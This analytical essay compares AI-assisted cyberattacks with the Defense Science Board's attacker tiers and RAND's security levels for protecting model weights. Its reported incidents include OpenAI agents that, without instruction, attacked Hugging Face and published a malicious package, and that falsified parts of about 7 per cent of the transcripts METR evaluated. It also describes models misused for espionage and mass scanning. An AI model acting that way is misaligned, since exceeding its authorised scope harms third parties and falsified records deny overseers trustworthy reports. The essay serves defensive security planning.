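Seven hundred agents would be a very large Tier IV team. If each had cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the total would have been about $118,000. The real cost may have been very different, because the agents were different models doing a different task. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that attackers may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives".

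But the Board's test for Tier VI is the number of operations, not participants, and most of these agents worked on the same attack. The Chinese campaign that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations is better evidence because it had many targets. In another of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, one model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company with basic techniques. These examples show that AI can attack or probe many targets at once, though mostly with Tier II methods, whereas a Tier VI state can run many operations that also involve spies and hardware.

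Large numbers of agents also make an attack harder to investigate. METR's three-person team used about $400,000 worth of AI services to study the Hugging Face attack, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

### Years of patience

The person or group behind the Jia Tan account spent a little over two years on XZ Utils. By comparison, each run in the incidents Anthropic investigated involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for a few days. None of these cases shows an AI system keeping a hidden operation going for months.

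AI could still reduce the work involved in a patient attack. An attacker posing as a contributor to an open-source project has to send useful improvements and answer messages, often for years, before the maintainers trust him. A model could do that work for many projects at once. If an attacker had an independent 1 per cent chance of gaining control of each of 200 projects, he would have about an 87 per cent chance of gaining control of at least one.

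He would still have to wait, because maintainers trust people partly for having known them a long time, and a faster model can't shorten that time. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent either. If one maintainer recognised a false contributor and published the evidence, the other 199 could check their own projects for similar accounts.

### Human agents and physical access

None of these AI incidents involved bribing an employee or visiting a building, and the Board's account of Tier VI relies heavily on both.

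A model could help an intelligence service choose whom to approach. In the Chinese campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its value to spies. A service could similarly use a model to search stolen emails for employees with money problems, and to write friendly messages in an employee's own language. But if the plan is to threaten an engineer through her brother abroad, somebody has to find him and make the threat believable, and the engineer then has to carry out the theft without losing her nerve.

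Physical access is even harder to automate. A model might help an engineer design an altered chip, but a person still has to install it in a computer and get that computer into the right delivery.

This could change as companies connect AI to machinery. Anthropic has announced a research preview of a shared standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. An agent that ran equipment in a chip factory would have some of the access of a Tier V insider. This is speculation, and Anthropic hasn't reported such an attack.

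### Do these attacks belong in the top tiers?

The case for placing AI-assisted attackers in Tiers V and VI relies on the Board's own definitions. Planting malicious code in a public package creates a vulnerability instead of exploiting an existing one, and the ability to create vulnerabilities separates Tier V from Tier IV. The Board also treated scale as one of the main differences between Tiers V and VI. In 2012, an attacker who wanted 700 skilled workers would have had to recruit and pay them, which few organisations other than states could do. Now an attacker may need only access to a model and enough computing power.

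The opposing argument is that these attacks were brief and soon discovered. PyPI removed the malicious package in about an hour. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI contacted it and learned that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. On this view, an agent that gets into a system for an afternoon hasn't matched the Soviet typewriter operation, which lasted about eight years and relied on people and hardware.

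"Soon discovered" is only partly true, though. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI says the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged in May, more than two months earlier. The company also missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. It didn't find a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August.

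An attacker who breaks in once may escape notice because nobody checked, but one who keeps returning for years has to hide the intrusions. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, but only on a small scale.

The Zero Energy result is also inconclusive. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

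A state might be able to do more with the same models than these incidents show. Nobody ordered the attacks on Hugging Face or the security company, so nobody told the agents to avoid detection or preserve their access for later, as an intelligence service would. But the tests ran without the safeguards that customers face, so an attacker would need to get similarly unrestricted access to the models.

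The PyPI package fits the Board's wording for Tier V, apart from the requirement that the attacker be a state, but its difficulty was closer to Tier II. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI for free, and the model used a new package instead of altering one that people already trusted. The SolarWinds hackers altered a product that its customers had good reason to trust. The Board's definition doesn't distinguish between these cases because it was written with factories and established suppliers in mind.

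The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI can help an attacker use some Tier V methods against software. It doesn't show that AI can lift an attacker to Tier VI.

### Skill without money or organisation

In the Board's pyramid, skill, money and organisation rise together. That was a reasonable assumption in 2012, because an attacker who wanted more skill usually had to hire skilled people, and a large staff needed wages and managers. Spyware vendors had already weakened this link by selling finished exploits. AI weakens it further because an attacker can have new skilled work done whenever he needs it, and AI agents can do some of the organising.

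The table compares two hypothetical attackers before and after they gain unrestricted access to a strong model. Its ratings are inferences.

| Attacker | Software skill | Organisation | Money | Spies and physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal working alone | Tier II | None | Little | None |
| The same criminal with the model | Tier III, perhaps IV | Much of a Tier IV team's labour | Little | None |
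| Small state with good spies but few programmers | Tier II | Good for spying, poor for hacking | Moderate | Strong |
| The same state with the model | Tier III, perhaps IV | Good for both | Moderate | Strong |

A criminal using an AI model doesn't fit any single tier. Tier II would leave out the zero-days he might use, and Tier IV would wrongly imply that he has plenty of money and professional colleagues. He might be able to break into a well-protected company but not know what to do with the engine drawings he finds there.

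The small state may be more dangerous. It already has the resources that AI can't supply, and the model provides the skill it lacked. Its spies could get a device into a building, and the model could write the device's software. That would give a Tier VI method to a state the Board would have ranked much lower.

The number of spies a state has would still limit how many operations it could run. Suppose an operation takes 5,000 hours of work, with 2,000 spent on programming and 3,000 on meeting informants and arranging access. If AI cuts the programming time by 90 per cent, the operation still takes 3,200 hours. Even if the programmers could retrain as spies, the state could run only about 56 per cent more operations with the same staff.

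An operation that consisted entirely of programming would take 500 hours instead of 5,000, so the state could run ten times as many. If it could get the same secret by planting code in software or by using spies, it would have a strong reason to plant the code and save its spies for targets that software can't reach.

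## Which tiers must an AI developer plan for?

A model that can break into a company's network is valuable to criminals and spies, so its developer is a target. The most important thing they could steal is the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

### Why strong attackers want the weights

RAND, an American research organisation, studied this kind of theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the budget of a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency at up to $10 million. Stealing GPT-4's weights through such an operation would therefore have cost up to about an eighth as much as training the model.

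A thief also gets the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't cut off his access by closing an account. The thief would still need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its calculations are arranged), though RAND thought he might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The weights are small enough to copy. Some leading models already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours. As with stolen drawings, the developer cannot remove the thief's copy afterwards.

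That copy loses value over time. On cyber tasks, open-weight models have recently matched closed models that were four to seven months older, so a stolen model may be unremarkable within about a year. Delaying a thief is therefore worth more to an AI developer than to the maker of a missile that will stay in service for 30 years. But a thief who gets the weights on the day the developer finishes them can use the model for months before open-weight models match it.

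### RAND's five categories

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably thwart attacks up to OC3. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

The last two columns of the table are inferences, since RAND doesn't use the Defense Science Board's tiers.

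| Category | Resources for one operation | Closest tiers | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | I, sometimes II | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | II | A professional with his own tools |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | III and smaller IV teams | RAND tells defenders to expect zero-days from here up |
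| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | IV and V, with some VI methods | The team includes spies and people who can break into buildings |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | V and VI | A top priority for one of the most capable states |

RAND based its categories on consultations with experts, and its notes don't cite the Board's report. For the study as a whole, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies. The two scales still both run from amateurs to a few powerful states and put spending at the top level at around a billion dollars.

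### Where the two scales disagree

The Board ranked attackers by their overall capability, while RAND ranks individual operations by what the attacker puts into them. China's intelligence services therefore belong to one of the Board's tiers, but their operations can fall anywhere on RAND's scale. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. At full budget, one OC5 operation would cost as much as 100 OC4 operations, so even a rich state has to choose its OC5 targets carefully.

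RAND's approach is more useful to a developer, who needs to know how much effort a state would put into attacking the company. For choosing a defence, though, it is more useful to have the Board's tiers, which classify attackers by the kind of flaw they use.

The scales also differ on which methods are hard. RAND asked its experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. They gave the most capable OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success by bribing or persuading an employee, but gave even OC5 attackers only a 20 to 40 per cent chance by planting a deliberate backdoor in the products or protocols that control access. The Board ranked these methods the other way round, with created vulnerabilities at Tier V and spies who bribe people at Tier VI. RAND's experts are more convincing here, because a criminal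 can offer an engineer money without an intelligence service behind him.

None of the Defense Science Board's six tiers covers insiders. A senior researcher who decides to sell the weights may have no hacking skill or budget, but he already has access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment.

RAND also set its budgets before AI could do much of an attacker's work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated research company cost $168, so an OC2 budget of $10,000 would now pay for about 60 runs. A developer who uses RAND's scale should probably expect more capable attacks from the lower categories than RAND did in 2024.

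### Which attackers a developer's promise covers

Anthropic has been fairly specific about which attackers it expects to keep out. When it introduced version 3 of its policy, it explained that the earlier policy required stricter safeguards once a model passed certain capability levels, including some against the theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic, one set of these safeguards, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who wanted its weights.

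In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The company says version 2.2 of its policy excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, whoever they worked for.

In the Board's terms, the standard covered Tiers I to III and criminal teams at Tier IV. It didn't cover a Tier VI service that had recruited an employee. It was also narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the matching number, because SL3 includes insiders as senior as a member of the research team. The company may still have defences against attackers outside the standard's scope, but it hasn't promised to be highly protected against them.

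Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies more on reporting. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. An appendix now covers the safety levels. The first Risk Report under version 3 included a section on the security of model weights, though Anthropic redacted at least one other appendix before publishing the report. Outside review is an improvement on a company's own word, provided the reviewers can see what the company withholds from the public.

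In the talk *Security*, an expert outside the companies who heads a task force on AI security said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. RAND's benchmark for SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a developer with weights on a laptop would not meet SL2, however much it had spent on its data centre.

### Leaks and thefts so far

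In the public cases, model weights got out through people who were allowed to have them, which took much less skill than attacks at the top of either scale. RAND counted at least one model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of its time. The two were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers before somebody posted it online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

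Carelessness can expose as much data as an attack. RAND's examples of bad configuration include an incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equal in size to 38 one-terabyte models.

Other secrets are at risk too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND study, cites another alleged insider theft. In February 2025, US prosecutors brought new charges against a former Google engineer, a Chinese national, over an alleged plan to steal AI technology.

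None of these is a confirmed theft of weights by a state. That isn't very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

A company with a leading closed model should therefore plan for methods from all six tiers. The leaks show that it can lose its weights without facing a skilled attacker, so the basic defences come first. But the weights are worth far more than an OC4 operation costs, and the states in Tiers V and VI can afford many such operations. A company that publishes its weights has no reason to protect them afterwards. The developer of a weak model may reasonably plan only for Tiers I to III.

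### Work on the highest level

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Several groups have since tried to make SL5 practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, are writing a technical roadmap and a standard. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues presented the first revision of a standard for AI data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want it to be easy to update and to reduce developers' productivity as little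 as possible, which matters because RAND's experts argued most about measures that would slow researchers down.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a national programme with US government involvement in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to reach that level. He also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, so a developer may need strong defences even if no state is interested in it.

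### How RAND's measures differ from SP 800-172

RAND's benchmarks and SP 800-172 both assume that some attackers will get past the outer defences, and both include decoys and penetration tests. RAND also lists SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 among its measures for SL3. The Pentagon was still defining Level 3 at the time, and RAND expected it to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors".

Level 3 takes its extra requirements from SP 800-172, so this is the closest thing to an outside opinion on how strong they are. It roughly matches the earlier grades, in which Tier III is the highest tier the 2021 edition can contain. Above that level, RAND's measures differ from the 2021 edition in four main ways.

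#### Limits on outgoing data

SP 800-172 relies on analysts to notice a suspicious transfer. At SL4, RAND would instead physically limit how much data can leave the place where the weights are, for example with limited-bandwidth cables. It suggests a limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, so a complete copy would take 20 years even if nobody noticed the theft.

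The thief may not need a complete copy. He could store each number less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16, and the model would still work fairly well. His copy would then be 250 gigabytes and take five years to steal. RAND therefore advises developers to set the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

In RAND's example for SL3, the account limits are too loose to enforce the total limit of 1 per cent that RAND also suggests. Approved researchers could each take out one gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove a 250-gigabyte copy of a model in five months, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model in a year.

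Some experts RAND interviewed called these limits an incredibly useful tool, while others said they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. A rough calculation supports the worry about legitimate use. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or some 260 words of English, far less than a popular chatbot needs to answer thousands of people at once. The developer could run many separate copies, each with its own limit, but would then have to guard them all.

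#### Hardware that never releases the weights

A system that holds drawings must show them to engineers in readable form, but people can use a model without reading its weights. RAND uses this difference, unlike SP 800-172, which was written for documents.

At SL4, confidential computing would keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. An intruder who took over the rest of the server would find only encrypted weights. In 2024 the technology was still immature for AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against someone with physical access to the hardware.

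For SL5, RAND proposed something like a hardware security module, a tamperproof device that banks and others use to store secret keys. The device can use a key without revealing it. RAND knew of no such device for AI models. Some researchers need full access to the weights, for instance to study how a model works, and would have to work on an isolated network.

#### Physical isolation

A contractor can pass CMMC Level 3 with software separation alone. At SL4, RAND requires separate machines with a few specified connections, kept in a room where phones and laptops aren't allowed. The developer also removes hardware it doesn't need, such as microphones and Wi-Fi parts.

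At SL5 the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. Staff inspect every device on that network often, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs. These inspections address the methods Project GUNMAN uncovered. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 offers little or no protection against those methods.

#### Insiders

RAND's SL3 has stricter versions of the 2021 edition's staff screening and two-person approval, both of which Level 3 omits. Under SL3, at most 20 people can copy the weights, and at most 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network. People with access to the weights are screened extensively every six months.

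SL4 adds a programme to check that staff are reliable, like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5 nobody may be alone with the system, and the company physically protects people with sensitive access so that they are harder to threaten. This protection would help the engineer whose brother a foreign service had threatened only if it also covered her family.

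Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

### SP 800-172 as a middle step

The best argument for using SP 800-172 is that assessors already know how to check whether an organization meets it. RAND says its own benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer that claims to be "at SL3" is largely relying on its own assessment.

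A separate study by RAND, which looked at industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, identified four things that make security rules work:

- capable leadership and institutions
- clear requirements
- checks on whether companies comply
- ways to enforce the rules.

SP 800-172 sets requirements and NIST publishes procedures for checking them, but enforcement comes through government contracts. A developer that adopted SP 800-172 voluntarily would have to hire its own assessors and could drop any requirement its researchers disliked.

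The argument against relying on SP 800-172 is that NIST wrote it for sensitive files on contractors' systems. A developer could meet all 35 requirements of the 2021 edition without limiting outgoing data, using hardware that keeps the model weights encrypted, or making the weights unreachable from its office network.

A certificate might even do harm. NIST aims the requirements at advanced persistent threats, so an investor or government minister could easily conclude that a certified developer can keep its weights from China or Russia, whereas RAND expected Level 3 to help against non-state attackers.

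Timing is also a problem. RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before paying for the next, but it adds that a company that needs several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest. One of these is a data centre with hardware limits on outgoing data. A developer that spent two years on certification before ordering one would have delayed the more important defence.

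On balance, SP 800-172 is a reasonable standard for a developer's offices and ordinary computers, but not for the systems that hold the weights. It fits the company's research secrets better than it fits the weights, because those secrets are in source code, documents and messages, much like the information SP 800-172 was written to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

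They are also harder to contain than weights, because a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. SP 800-172 partly supports this by requiring companies to isolate systems and regularly reassess who needs access. Neither measure would stop a researcher from explaining a technique at a conference.
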